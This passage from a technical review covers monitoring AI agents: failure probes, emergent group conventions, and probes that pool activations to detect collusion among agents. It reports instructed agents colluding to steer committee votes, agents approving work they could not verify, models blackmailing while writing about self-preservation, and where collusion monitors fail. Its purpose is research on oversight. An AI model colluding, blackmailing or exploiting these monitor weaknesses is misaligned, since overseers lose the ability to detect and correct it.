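$$p_s = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{successful steps with reward} \le r_t\}}{n_s + 1}, \qquad p_f = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{failing steps with reward} \ge r_t\}}{n_f + 1} .$$

A step counts as failing if $p_f \ge 0.1$ and $p_s < 0.1$, and as successful if $p_s \ge 0.1$ and $p_f < 0.1$. Suppose each group has 99 steps and the new step has a reward of 0.3. If 4 of the successful steps have a reward of 0.3 or lower and 39 of the failing steps have a reward of 0.3 or higher, then $p_s = 0.05$ and $p_f = 0.40$, so the new step counts as failing.

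The method guarantees at most a 10% chance of labeling a successful step "failing", and at most a 10% chance of labeling a failing step "successful". This holds if the new steps and the reference steps are independent draws from the same distribution, which is doubtful for steps from one run or for unfamiliar tasks. The guarantee also depends on the reference groups being correct, and it doesn't cover the probe's accuracy.

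The guarantee also doesn't cover causes. The reward $r_t$ measures the agent's prospects after step $t$, not how much that step contributed to them. If an error at step 2 lowers the average reward from 0.8 to 0.1 and the agent never recovers, every later step may be labeled "failing", however sensible it was. The drop in reward between steps would point to the error, but the labels depend only on the reward's level at each step.

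The probes were right in 83% to 100% of cases on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and in 60% to 95% on ALFWorld. Every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of 5%, which would happen if each step had only 20 test cases. On ScienceWorld, the probes were already perfect at step 2, when the agent had hardly done anything, so they may have been detecting which tasks were difficult. Steering at step 3 raised the agent's accuracy by only 1.1%, a result Kaur and colleagues call preliminary.

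### Sparse features in robot policies

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) tests more directly, in robots, whether features at single moments carry information about a whole run. It studies OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The researchers recorded 500 simulated runs of ten tasks, of which 51.6% succeeded, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. A predictor then used each feature's average over the latest 40 time steps to estimate whether the run would fail.

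On 95 held-out runs, the AUROC was 0.81 with sparse features and 0.80 with raw activations, so the features kept nearly all the predictive information. Rogers and colleagues also estimated a point of no return for each failed run by restoring earlier simulator states and letting the robot continue from there. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 with features and 0.65 with raw activations.

Much of this early prediction could come from recognising the task. Success rates ranged from 12% for putting two coffee pots on a stove to 80% for putting away a book. Ranking all 500 runs only by their task's success rate gives an AUROC of about 0.70. The paper's baseline always predicts the most common outcome, so it doesn't test this explanation.

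The warnings also involved a trade-off between catching failures early and avoiding false alarms. At a low threshold, the predictor flagged 88% of failures before the point of no return but raised a false alarm in 64% of successful runs. At a high threshold, these figures fell to 33% and 14%.

Some features were strongly associated with whether a run succeeded. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and of the 30 in which feature 1578 was most active, 28 succeeded. Feature 467's top 30 runs also included 29 failures, but all 30 came from the coffee-pot task, where about 26 of 30 runs would fail anyway. Feature 480 is more informative because its runs covered four tasks, and high activity coincided with the arm hovering almost motionless near an object. The researchers picked these features as the most extreme of 2,048, so the associations would probably be weaker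 in new runs. They describe the features as markers of success or failure, not causes.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) gave features names such as "gripper closing next" and kept a name only if it was right at least 90% of the time on new runs. Their monitor records whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it switches on and off. On the robot model π0.5, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for raw activations, and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs instead of 6%.

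These figures are much higher than those of Rogers and colleagues, but they mostly measure the detection of failures already in progress, which is easier. The alarm typically came 10 steps after the failure had begun. When Ahmed and colleagues scored a third robot model only on the opening moments of each run, the AUROC was 0.58 on one task and 0.72 on another.

The features' history also mattered. Using only the features active at the current moment lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.81 on one set of OpenVLA tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on another. A feature for closing the gripper is normal just before a grasp but suspicious if it keeps switching on without one, and distinguishing the two cases requires the feature's history.

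Ahmed and colleagues also forced named features to stay strongly active. On OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features. On π0.5, one feature correctly predicted movement in one direction, but forcing it on cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%.

Naming the type of failure was harder than detecting one. A language model that read the record of active features correctly identified the type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. On a physical robot, the main monitor's AUROC was 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on the other, and neither result was clearly better than chance. Operators had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left the monitor little to detect.

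### How far the web study generalises

The web study covers one small model, one main prompt design and one kind of error. It shows that methods developed on short, fixed inputs can fail on an agent, but not how often they fail or whether acting as an agent is the reason. Most of the tests concerned a single step, and a long document with a list of options could cause the same difficulties. Only the divergence of the paired runs clearly depends on a sequence of actions. Aghzal and colleagues didn't measure how invented actions affected the outcome of a run, so their results concern errors in steps, not the failure of whole tasks.

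Prediction has the broadest support from other models. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on single tool calls. Probes detected wrong calls with an AUROC above 0.80 for most of the models analysed, and AUROC was about 0.06 higher for the largest models than for those with about 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected others. However, the probes read the activation after the model had finished writing the call, so the results provide little evidence about whether probes could give early warning.

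The evidence for steering is more mixed. Li and Li found gains that depended on the chosen direction in five of seven models. The evidence that the cause of invented page elements is spread over many components comes from only one model. Repeating the component tests on larger models would show whether that holds more widely. Researchers could also test any explanation more sharply by using saved copies of web pages. They could add or remove a search box, leave the rest of the page unchanged, and check whether the explanation predicts when the agent invents one.

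## Group experiments: behaviour that no single agent shows

When several agents reach a decision together, testing each agent alone can miss what decides the outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Their agents had no detectable preference between two letters on the first move, yet populations of them came to favour one.

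### How a population settles on a letter

In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents pick a letter from a list without seeing each other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt shows each agent its last five encounters, including its partners' choices. It describes a game between two players and never mentions a population, so nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

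The main experiments used 24 agents, ten letters and four models, which were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. All the agents in a population ran on the same model. The populations came to agree on a single letter, as did larger ones of up to 200 agents. Some letters won much more often than others, even with Llama 2 and Claude, which showed no significant preference in their first choices.

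The source of the bias is easiest to see with the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move and 48.7% on its second, neither significantly different from 50%, but 56.3% on its third. The table compares its third moves after histories that are identical except that the letters are swapped. An unbiased agent would have the same number in both columns.

| First two encounters | Chose M | Chose Q after the same history with letters swapped |
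|---|---|---|
| Failed with Q, then failed with M | 0.549 | 0.152 |
| Failed with Q, then matched on M | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Matched on Q, then failed with Q | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Matched on M twice | 0.999 | 0.989 |

Nearly four-fifths of the imbalance comes from the first row, where the agent has failed with both letters. The preference then reinforces itself. Experienced agents play M more often, so their partners see and match on M more often, and an agent that has just matched nearly always repeats the letter.

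### Predicting the group from its members

The agents were therefore unbiased only in the narrow sense that they showed no bias when their memory was empty. Testing single agents in other memory states can reveal the bias. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded a model's probability of choosing each of two words in all 1,365 possible memory states. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations, and the results closely matched those of populations that ran the actual models.

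For very large populations, they replaced the simulation with an equation. If $x_k$ is the share of agents in memory state $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting one in state $j$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j) .$$

The stored choices of single agents determine every $P_k(i,j)$, so the parts and the rule for combining them are enough to work out what the population does. This is close to weak emergence, since working out a population's behaviour usually requires computing each step. The equation offers a partial shortcut because it can also be used to check whether a consensus is stable. For Llama and the words "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable, and large populations did fail to agree.

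Flint and colleagues tested 11 word pairs on four models. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Group size also affected how predictable the outcome was. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten and 98% with a hundred. Testing a small group can therefore be as misleading about larger groups as testing one agent.

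In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may simply be reproducing research they saw in training. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and described repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. They also argue that the rule for updating memory after a match makes agreement trivial.

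In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that agents who stuck with their first success would prevent general agreement, because different pairs match on different letters. Knowing the game also doesn't determine which letter wins. In their original experiments, agents that always played the losing letter could overturn an established convention, but the share needed ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter, which would be strange if the models were following a memorised script. The data leakage objection is stronger against treating these populations as models of human society than against using them to predict the group's behaviour, where the source of the agents' responses matters less.

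### Conformity in debates

Agents in a debate see several answers at once and can revise their own in each round. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model from the physics of magnets to this setting. Each agent's choice counts as +1 or −1, and $m_t$ is the average choice in round $t$. Leaving out random variation, a simplified form of the model is

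$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left[\frac{\lambda z\, m_t + h}{T}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the agents' tendency to conform, $z$ the number of others each one sees, $h$ their own bias, and $T$ the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In a large group, even a tiny bias can produce near-unanimity once $\lambda z/T$ exceeds 1. In groups of the usual size, the change is more gradual.

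Suppose $\lambda z = 2$, $h = 0.1$ and $T = 1$. In the first round, before the agents see any answers, 55% choose the favoured option. By the seventh round, 98% do. If $T = 4$ instead, the share starts at about 51% and never rises above 53%.

Okawa tested the model on choices without a correct answer, such as whether Jane or John should get a set of tasks. Weak biases grew into nearly unanimous choices at low temperatures but not at high ones. The pattern was similar on realistic tasks. At a temperature of 0.1, agents choosing investments agreed on US stocks within one or two rounds of discussion, and GPT-3.5 agents judging pairs of answers came to favour those written by GPT-3.5.

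Comparing temperatures doesn't isolate the effect of debate, because a low temperature also makes an agent's choices more one-sided when it answers alone. The growth of the bias from round to round is better evidence of that effect. Okawa estimated a negative $\lambda$ for the GPT models, which in this equation means that agents move away from the majority. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano was one of the models in which weak biases grew into a group norm, so conformity as the equation defines it can't fully explain this growth.

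Mixing models weakened the norm. In groups of three agents using the same model, the final average choice ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 as Okawa varied the bias. In groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Okawa attributes this to the models tipping towards consensus at different points, which makes their average change more smoothly. Opposite biases cancelling out may also account for some of the reduction. Parameters fitted only to single-model groups predicted the mixed groups well, another case where knowledge of the members helped predict a new whole. Mixing temperatures within a group also reduced bias and improved performance on both realistic tasks.

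The equation gives every visible agent equal influence. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that agents align with more capable models as well as with the majority, so the equation may need a separate weight for each speaker to describe a debate among different models accurately.

### Information that only the group carries

Another way to look for group effects is to measure how much the agents' behaviour reveals jointly that it doesn't reveal separately. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits of uncertainty about $Y$ that disappear when someone learns $X$. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the information that several parts carry into shares that are never negative. For two parts, the division is

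$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S, \qquad I(X_i;Y) = R + U_i .$$

The redundant share $R$ is available from either part, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unique to one part, and the synergistic share $S$ is available only from both together. These are three equations with four unknowns, so one share needs its own definition. Williams and Beer define redundancy: for each possible outcome, take the smaller of the two amounts of information that the parts give about it, then average over outcomes. Synergy follows as

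$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + R .$$

The table applies this to fair coin flips. The flips are independent except in the first row, where the two parts are copies of each other.

| Outcome | Bits from both parts | Bits from either part alone | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value that both copies share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
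| AND | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A record of both flips | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Exclusive-or is pure synergy under any division of this kind. Neither part alone gives any information about the outcome, so the redundant and unique shares must be zero.

In the last row, the definition gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, even though each flip supplies a different half of the record and the natural answer is one unique bit from each. This happens because the definition compares how much the parts reveal and ignores whether they reveal the same thing. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the measure doesn't fully capture redundancy and proposes another. Researchers have since suggested many alternatives, and *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) shows that one well-behaved division for two parts can't be extended to the general scheme for more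 parts.

An older measure doesn't require the choice because it gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains. But a difference of zero can mean that neither is present or that both are present in equal amounts.

### Synergy in a guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies this decomposition to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guesses a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten make the same guess, the total is always a multiple of ten, so the group keeps overshooting and undershooting most targets. To hit those targets, some agents have to adjust differently from others.

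Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the instructions for the game. The second gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess.

One test measured synergy, the information about two agents' next guesses that is available only from their current guesses taken together. Riedl compared the result with shuffled versions of the same game. Some shuffles exchanged guesses between agents within a round, which destroys stable roles, and others rearranged blocks of rounds, which breaks up the sequence of moves. About 32% of groups had significantly more synergy than their shuffled versions. The share was 37% with plain instructions, 44% with personas and 18% with the added instruction.

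The condition with the added instruction showed the least synergy on this test but was in other ways the most coordinated. It was the only condition in which the guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error, although the third agent's guesses added almost no information beyond the best pair's. The agents had also settled into more distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others.

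Despite these differences, success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share a goal and also contribute different things. An analysis of whether the added instruction improved performance by increasing synergy was inconclusive (p = 0.053).

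### How much the measure decides

The outcome in the main synergy test is a pair of future guesses, so the test has the same form as the last row of the coin table. Two agents that ignored each other and repeated their own last moves could therefore score up to one bit of synergy. Shuffling also disrupts such habits, so a higher score than the shuffled data doesn't rule them out.

Riedl used stricter baselines to deal with this kind of problem, and the choice of baseline changed which condition showed synergy. The table gives p-values from a version that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two.

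| Removed before testing | Plain | Personas | Personas and added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trends over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Behaviour of simulated agents that don't coordinate | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl puts more trust in the second row, which is reasonable because it excludes what independent agents would do anyway. But in that row, the evidence for synergy in the first two conditions disappears. Another check used a redundancy measure that gives higher values. Riedl says this makes the synergy estimates more conservative, but by the formula for $S$ it raises them by one bit for each extra bit of redundancy, if the other terms stay the same.

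Short games cause a separate problem, because chance patterns in a small sample look like information. For two variables with $r$ and $c$ possible values and $n$ observations, the usual approximation for this error is

$$\frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

Two agents with two possible moves each have four joint states in the current round and four in the next. With ten observations, completely random play would appear to carry about 0.65 bits of information from one round to the next, compared with about 0.065 bits with 100 observations. Riedl limits this error by using few levels, smoothed estimates and comparisons with shuffled data. Games also end when a group succeeds, so the best groups have the shortest records.

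A second test takes the information that the group's current error carries about its next error and subtracts the information that each agent carries about that next error. A positive result is supposed to mean that the whole predicts more than the sum of its parts. Riedl then subtracts the typical score of shuffled data, and some corrected scores reach 4.9. With two levels, the original score can't exceed one bit, so the shuffled scores must have been far below zero. A positive corrected score therefore shows that a group differs from its shuffled version, but the whole may still predict less than the sum of its parts.

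The experiment gives good evidence that prompts change how agents coordinate, but much weaker evidence about how much synergy the groups had or whether synergy helped them.

### Asking the agents

Statistics on a group's behaviour are hard to interpret, so it might be easier to ask the agents. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue that groups of language agents are unusually interpretable for such complex systems. A cell in the Game of Life is easy to understand because it is simple. A language agent is complicated, but it communicates in words, leaves notes and files that people can read, and can answer questions about its decisions.

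In Riedl's experiment, the agents' written reasoning helped explain why some groups failed. Groups running on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly. Their reasoning showed a likely cause. An agent would note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, then reread the instructions in search of a whole number between them, overlooking that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl added a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it, and the groups became more reliable. This remedy would have been hard to find from the numbers alone.

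Questioning individual agents can't explain the convention that emerges in the naming game. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, every answer was one opponent. That was a fair reading of the prompt, but even a perfectly honest agent can't explain a population's convention without information about the population. The drift towards M happened across many encounters, and no single agent saw them all.

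Agents may also be wrong about themselves. Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanations can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking them against other evidence. In the blackmail experiments of Macar and colleagues, for example, the models wrote about self-preservation, but removing those statements barely changed what they did.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, raise the possibility that models use distinctions for which people have no concept, and that these spread between agents while remaining only partly visible in their messages. They argue that the space of possible distinctions is larger than the space of human descriptions. This doesn't show that trained models use the extra distinctions, and they leave that question to future experiments. Even without such distinctions, the ordinary limits of self-report mean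 that hypotheses drawn from conversation need testing, as Riedl tested one with the added line.

### What the behaviour leaves open

Group experiments show that testing agents separately can give the wrong prediction for the group. The error may come from the choice of tests, since Flint and colleagues recovered the group's behaviour by testing single agents in every memory state. But the probabilities they stored record only how often the model chooses each word after a given history, and don't show what in the network produces that preference.

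Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht make this criticism of research on agent groups generally, including work on the naming game, in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025). They propose looking inside the models for the components that carry influence from one agent to another, such as attention heads that copy a harmful word from another agent's message. Their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

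The naming game would be a good place to start, because two histories that differ only in swapped letters form the closely matched pair that activation patching requires. Researchers could transfer activations between the two prompts, find the components that make Llama 3.1 favour M after two failures, and alter those components. If populations of the altered agents then settled on Q and M equally often, the experiment would connect a mechanism inside one agent to the group's convention.

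## Combining activation readings from several agents

Group experiments show how the members of a group behave. A monitor with access to the models can also run a probe on each agent's activations and combine the scores into one judgement about the group, without knowing which agents, if any, are acting together. This is like pooling token scores over a text, but with a few agents instead of thousands of tokens. A group of $n$ agents has $2^n - n - 1$ possible subgroups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and 247 for eight.

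### The likelihood ratio for a subgroup

Suppose a monitor suspects one particular subgroup $G$. The evidence in the scores $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$ is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_G(s) = \frac{p_G(s)}{p_0(s)},$$

where $p_G(s)$ is the probability density of these scores if $G$ colludes and $p_0(s)$ is their density if nobody does. A classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that raising an alarm when this ratio is high catches the most collusion for any given false alarm rate.

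When $G$ is unknown, Rose and colleagues describe two options. A monitor can take the largest ratio over all subgroups, or it can average the ratios with weights $\pi(G)$ that sum to one:

$$\max_G \Lambda_G(s) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_G \pi(G)\,\Lambda_G(s).$$

The ratio has a simple form if the scores are independent, honest agents' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and collusion raises an agent's mean score by $\mu$. Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, use this model, which gives

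$$\Lambda_G(s) = \exp\Big(\mu \sum_{i \in G} s_i - \frac{|G|\,\mu^2}{2}\Big).$$

If $\mu$ is also unknown, the monitor can use the value that maximizes the ratio. It then ranks subgroups by their total score divided by the square root of their size, provided the total is positive.

### One strong signal or four weak ones

The table compares three pooling rules on two committees of five agents. In the first committee, one agent scores 5 and the others score 0. In the second, four agents score 1.8 and the fifth scores 0. Each rule's threshold keeps false alarms at or below 1% in the normal model.

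| Rule | One strong signal | Four weak signals | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 5.00 | 1.80 | 2.88 |
| Mean score | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| Best subgroup of two or more (total divided by root of size) | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.37 |

The highest score flags only the committee with the strong signal, and the mean flags only the committee with four weak signals. The best-subgroup rule flags both, but it is less sensitive to a single agent than the highest-score rule. A lone score of 3 would trigger the highest-score rule, but the best-subgroup rule would reduce it to 2.12.

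Maximising and averaging can also disagree. If $\mu = 2$, the largest ratio is 403 for the committee with the strong signal and 602 for the committee with four weak signals, so maximising ranks the weak signals higher. The averages, with equal weights for all 26 subgroups, are 76 and 54, so averaging ranks the strong signal higher. It does so because four pairs in the first committee reach 403, while only one subgroup in the second reaches 602 and the next highest ratio there is 122.

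Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best for every subgroup and signal strength, and they think none is likely to exist. In the normal model no such rule can exist, because the best test for agents 1 and 2 adds their two scores, the best test for agents 3 and 4 adds theirs, and a single rule can't do both.

Requiring the rule to treat all agents alike doesn't solve the problem. Addario-Berry and colleagues show that if the subgroup's size and $\mu$ are known and every subgroup of that size is equally likely, the averaged ratio gives the lowest sum of false alarm rate and average miss rate. But this rule changes with $\mu$. It ranks groups almost exactly by their mean score when $\mu$ is small, and depends mostly on the highest-scoring subgroup when $\mu$ is large.

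The size of the subgroup matters as much as the strength of the signal. Addario-Berry and colleagues prove how large $\mu$ has to be for simpler tests to be reliable. For 100 agents and a combined error rate of at most 10%, their formulas guarantee success at these values:

| Colluding agents | Search for the highest-scoring subgroup | Total score of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 6.4 | 24.5 |
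| 50 of 100 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Both tests may work with weaker signals, since these are guarantees and not minimum requirements.

Research on much larger collections tends to favour averaging. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) proves that, as the number of parts grows, the highest score can detect anything that is detectable if very few parts have raised scores. Other rules can do much better when the number of raised scores is around the square root of the total. In simulations with 10,000 and one million scores, a weighted average of likelihood ratios seemed to do better overall than two rules based on maxima (Walther, 2011, *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*). For a signal that covers a stretch of unknown length, *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (Chan and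 Walther, 2011) similarly reports that averaging is optimal for all but the shortest signals, which are the only ones for which taking the maximum is optimal.

These results may not apply to a committee of four. Walther found that the large-sample theory was a poor guide even with a million scores.

### Results on new tasks

Rose and colleagues tested pooling rules on NARCBench, a set of simulated group tasks, with four open-weight models. They trained the probes on committees of four, in which two members had instructions to steer the vote together. They ran 50 scenarios, each with and without colluders, and kept the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for their assigned option and showed some sign of coordinating.

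They compared five rules:

- **Highest score** is the likelihood-ratio test if only one agent's score is raised.
- **Split** subtracts the mean of the two lowest scores from the mean of the two highest. It is the likelihood-ratio test if exactly two of the four scores are raised by the same amount and the honest average is unknown.
- **Score pattern** is a classifier trained on the mean, variance and range of the scores and on the split.
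- **Sorted activations** is a classifier trained on the agents' activation vectors, placed in order of their probe scores.
- **Similarity** is the average similarity between the agents' activation vectors, and uses no probe scores.

The split helps when a new task raises every agent's score equally, because the subtraction cancels the change. The likelihood-ratio interpretations assume that scores are independent, an assumption that Rose and colleagues acknowledge will generally not hold. Agents in a committee read the same messages, so their scores are likely to move together. Rose and colleagues did not test the average over subgroups.

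The table gives AUROC on two sets of tasks that were not used to train the probes. The number before the slash is for group work such as code review, stock analysis and news writing, and the number after it is for a blackjack game in which two of four players secretly cooperate.

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
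| Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Score pattern | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted activations | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Similarity | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

The best rule for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on blackjack, but no rule was best in every case. Results on the training task didn't help in choosing one either. On GPT-OSS, similarity was the only rule that worked well on blackjack, yet it scored 0.91 on the training task while the other four scored 1.00. Choosing the rule that did best on the other group tasks would have given at least 0.99 on blackjack for every model, so testing on varied tasks can help in choosing a rule.

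A high AUROC did not always mean a usable alarm. On the group work with Llama, the split had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38% of collusion at a 1% false alarm rate. The 38% figure is rough because there were only 36 honest runs.

Collusion was harder to detect in larger groups on some tasks. With two colluders among eight Qwen3 agents, the AUROC on the group work was 0.58 for the split and 0.51 for the highest score. One likely reason for the drop is that the highest of six honest scores tends to exceed the highest of two. On blackjack, all five rules still had an AUROC above 0.99.

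Transfer was also weak when nobody had instructed the agents to collude. In one test, two agents reviewed each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending each other enough to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers classed as collusion, such as approving work it couldn't verify. Sorted activations reached an AUROC of 0.73 and similarity reached 0.64, while the three rules based only on probe scores were at chance (0.49 to 0.51). Rose and colleagues can't say whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly, so the probes may have missed collusion or there may have been little to find.

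### Scores that contain the outcome

Mohsin and Rahman examined what such group scores measure, using NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios with Qwen3-14B. One problem they found is that a monitor that scores a run after the vote can simply detect the result, because a collusion attempt counts as successful only if every colluder votes for the target option. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using activations.

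Their control scores each group after the last round of discussion but before the vote, and counts every attempt, including the 588 of 1,000 that failed. The voting rule then detects nothing. Two language models that read the public conversation had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it.

Leaving out failed attempts biases the sample toward groups whose aims are easier to see, even if the scoring takes place before the vote. At least one colluder argued publicly for the target in 81% of successful attempts, but in only 43% of all attempts.

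It is unclear how much this problem affects the NARCBench results. Mohsin and Rahman say that Rose and colleagues scored the committees after the vote. In one part of the revised NARCBench paper, the activations come from the three discussion rounds, and in another they come from the final recommendations. On the new tasks, the activations come from the final phase, when agents on some tasks approve or reject the work. But the runs on these new tasks include failed attempts, which should reduce the leak.

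### The same instruction, a different decision

A probe may also detect the instruction to collude instead of the decision to collude, so Mohsin and Rahman added agents that refuse. Their prompts contained the colluders' instruction plus a statement that they had decided not to follow it.

Mohsin and Rahman also ran 900 groups in which selected agents received the instruction and could join or refuse. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate joiners from refusers can't rely on the instruction, because both received it.

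The table compares three probes. The middle columns give the AUROC for telling colluders from agents with the added refusal sentence, and the last column gives the share of all collusion attempts caught before the vote at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Training examples | Full context | Instruction and private messages removed | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents (the published method) | 0.46 | not reported | 6% |
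| Colluders, honest agents, refusers and other agents resembling colluders | 1.00 | 0.61 | 86% |
| Free choices: joiners and refusers | 0.93 | 0.73 | 19% |

The perfect score of the probe trained with refusers may come partly from the extra sentence in the refusers' prompts. To check this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, that sentence and the private messages, and had the model reread the same public messages. The score fell, but it fell less on a code-review task (to 0.75) and with two other models (to 0.77 and 0.80).

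After the removal, colluders and refusers differ only in the words they wrote in public, so the activations can reflect the decision only through those words. A low score on this test therefore doesn't show that the original activations contained no other trace of the decision. The same limitation applies to the free-choice probe's 0.73.

Comparing groups with the same input gives stronger evidence. In some groups, the agents with the instruction neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe trained with refusers still flagged 59% of these groups, compared with 90% of the groups in which agents acted on the instruction and 5% of the refusers' groups. Its flags mostly depended on the instruction, but the gap between 59% and 90% suggests that it also detected something about what the agents chose.

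The free-choice probe separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). However, an agent's context includes its own private reply, so the probe may partly detect an agreement the agent has already written. Consistent with this, its worst false alarms came from agents that had privately agreed to coordinate for honest reasons. Adding examples of honest coordination and other harmless behaviour to its training data raised the share of attempts it caught from 19% to 45%, but the probe that mostly detects the instruction caught 86%.

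The probe trained with refusers may also detect something broader than the instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned agents on colluders' replies, which made the agents pursue the target even when no prompt mentioned collusion. The probe distinguished these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it detects a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from, but they acknowledge that it could instead be detecting some other trace of the colluders' replies.

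In another experiment, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. The rate of successful collusion fell from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction did not reduce it. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The direction therefore influences whether collusion succeeds but is not enough to produce it.

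### Accurate for the group, wrong about its members

A pooled score can be accurate even if the agents' individual scores measure something other than what the group decided. Suppose a probe perfectly detects the instruction to collude and nothing else. If 100 groups receive the instruction and all collude, and 100 others don't receive it and don't collude, the pooled score has an AUROC of 1.00. If half of the instructed groups refuse, the AUROC falls to 0.83 with the same probe and pooling rule. A benchmark in which every instructed group colludes therefore can't show whether the score tracks the group's decision or only the instruction.

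Such a probe can still be useful to an operator who can't see the agents' instructions and wants to know whether someone has told them to collude. But the score wouldn't explain why one instructed committee voted for the target and another didn't.

Better pooling can't correct this. Mohsin and Rahman tested a likelihood-ratio rule that adds up each agent's log-likelihood ratio,

$$\ell_i = \log \frac{p_1(s_i)}{p_0(s_i)},$$

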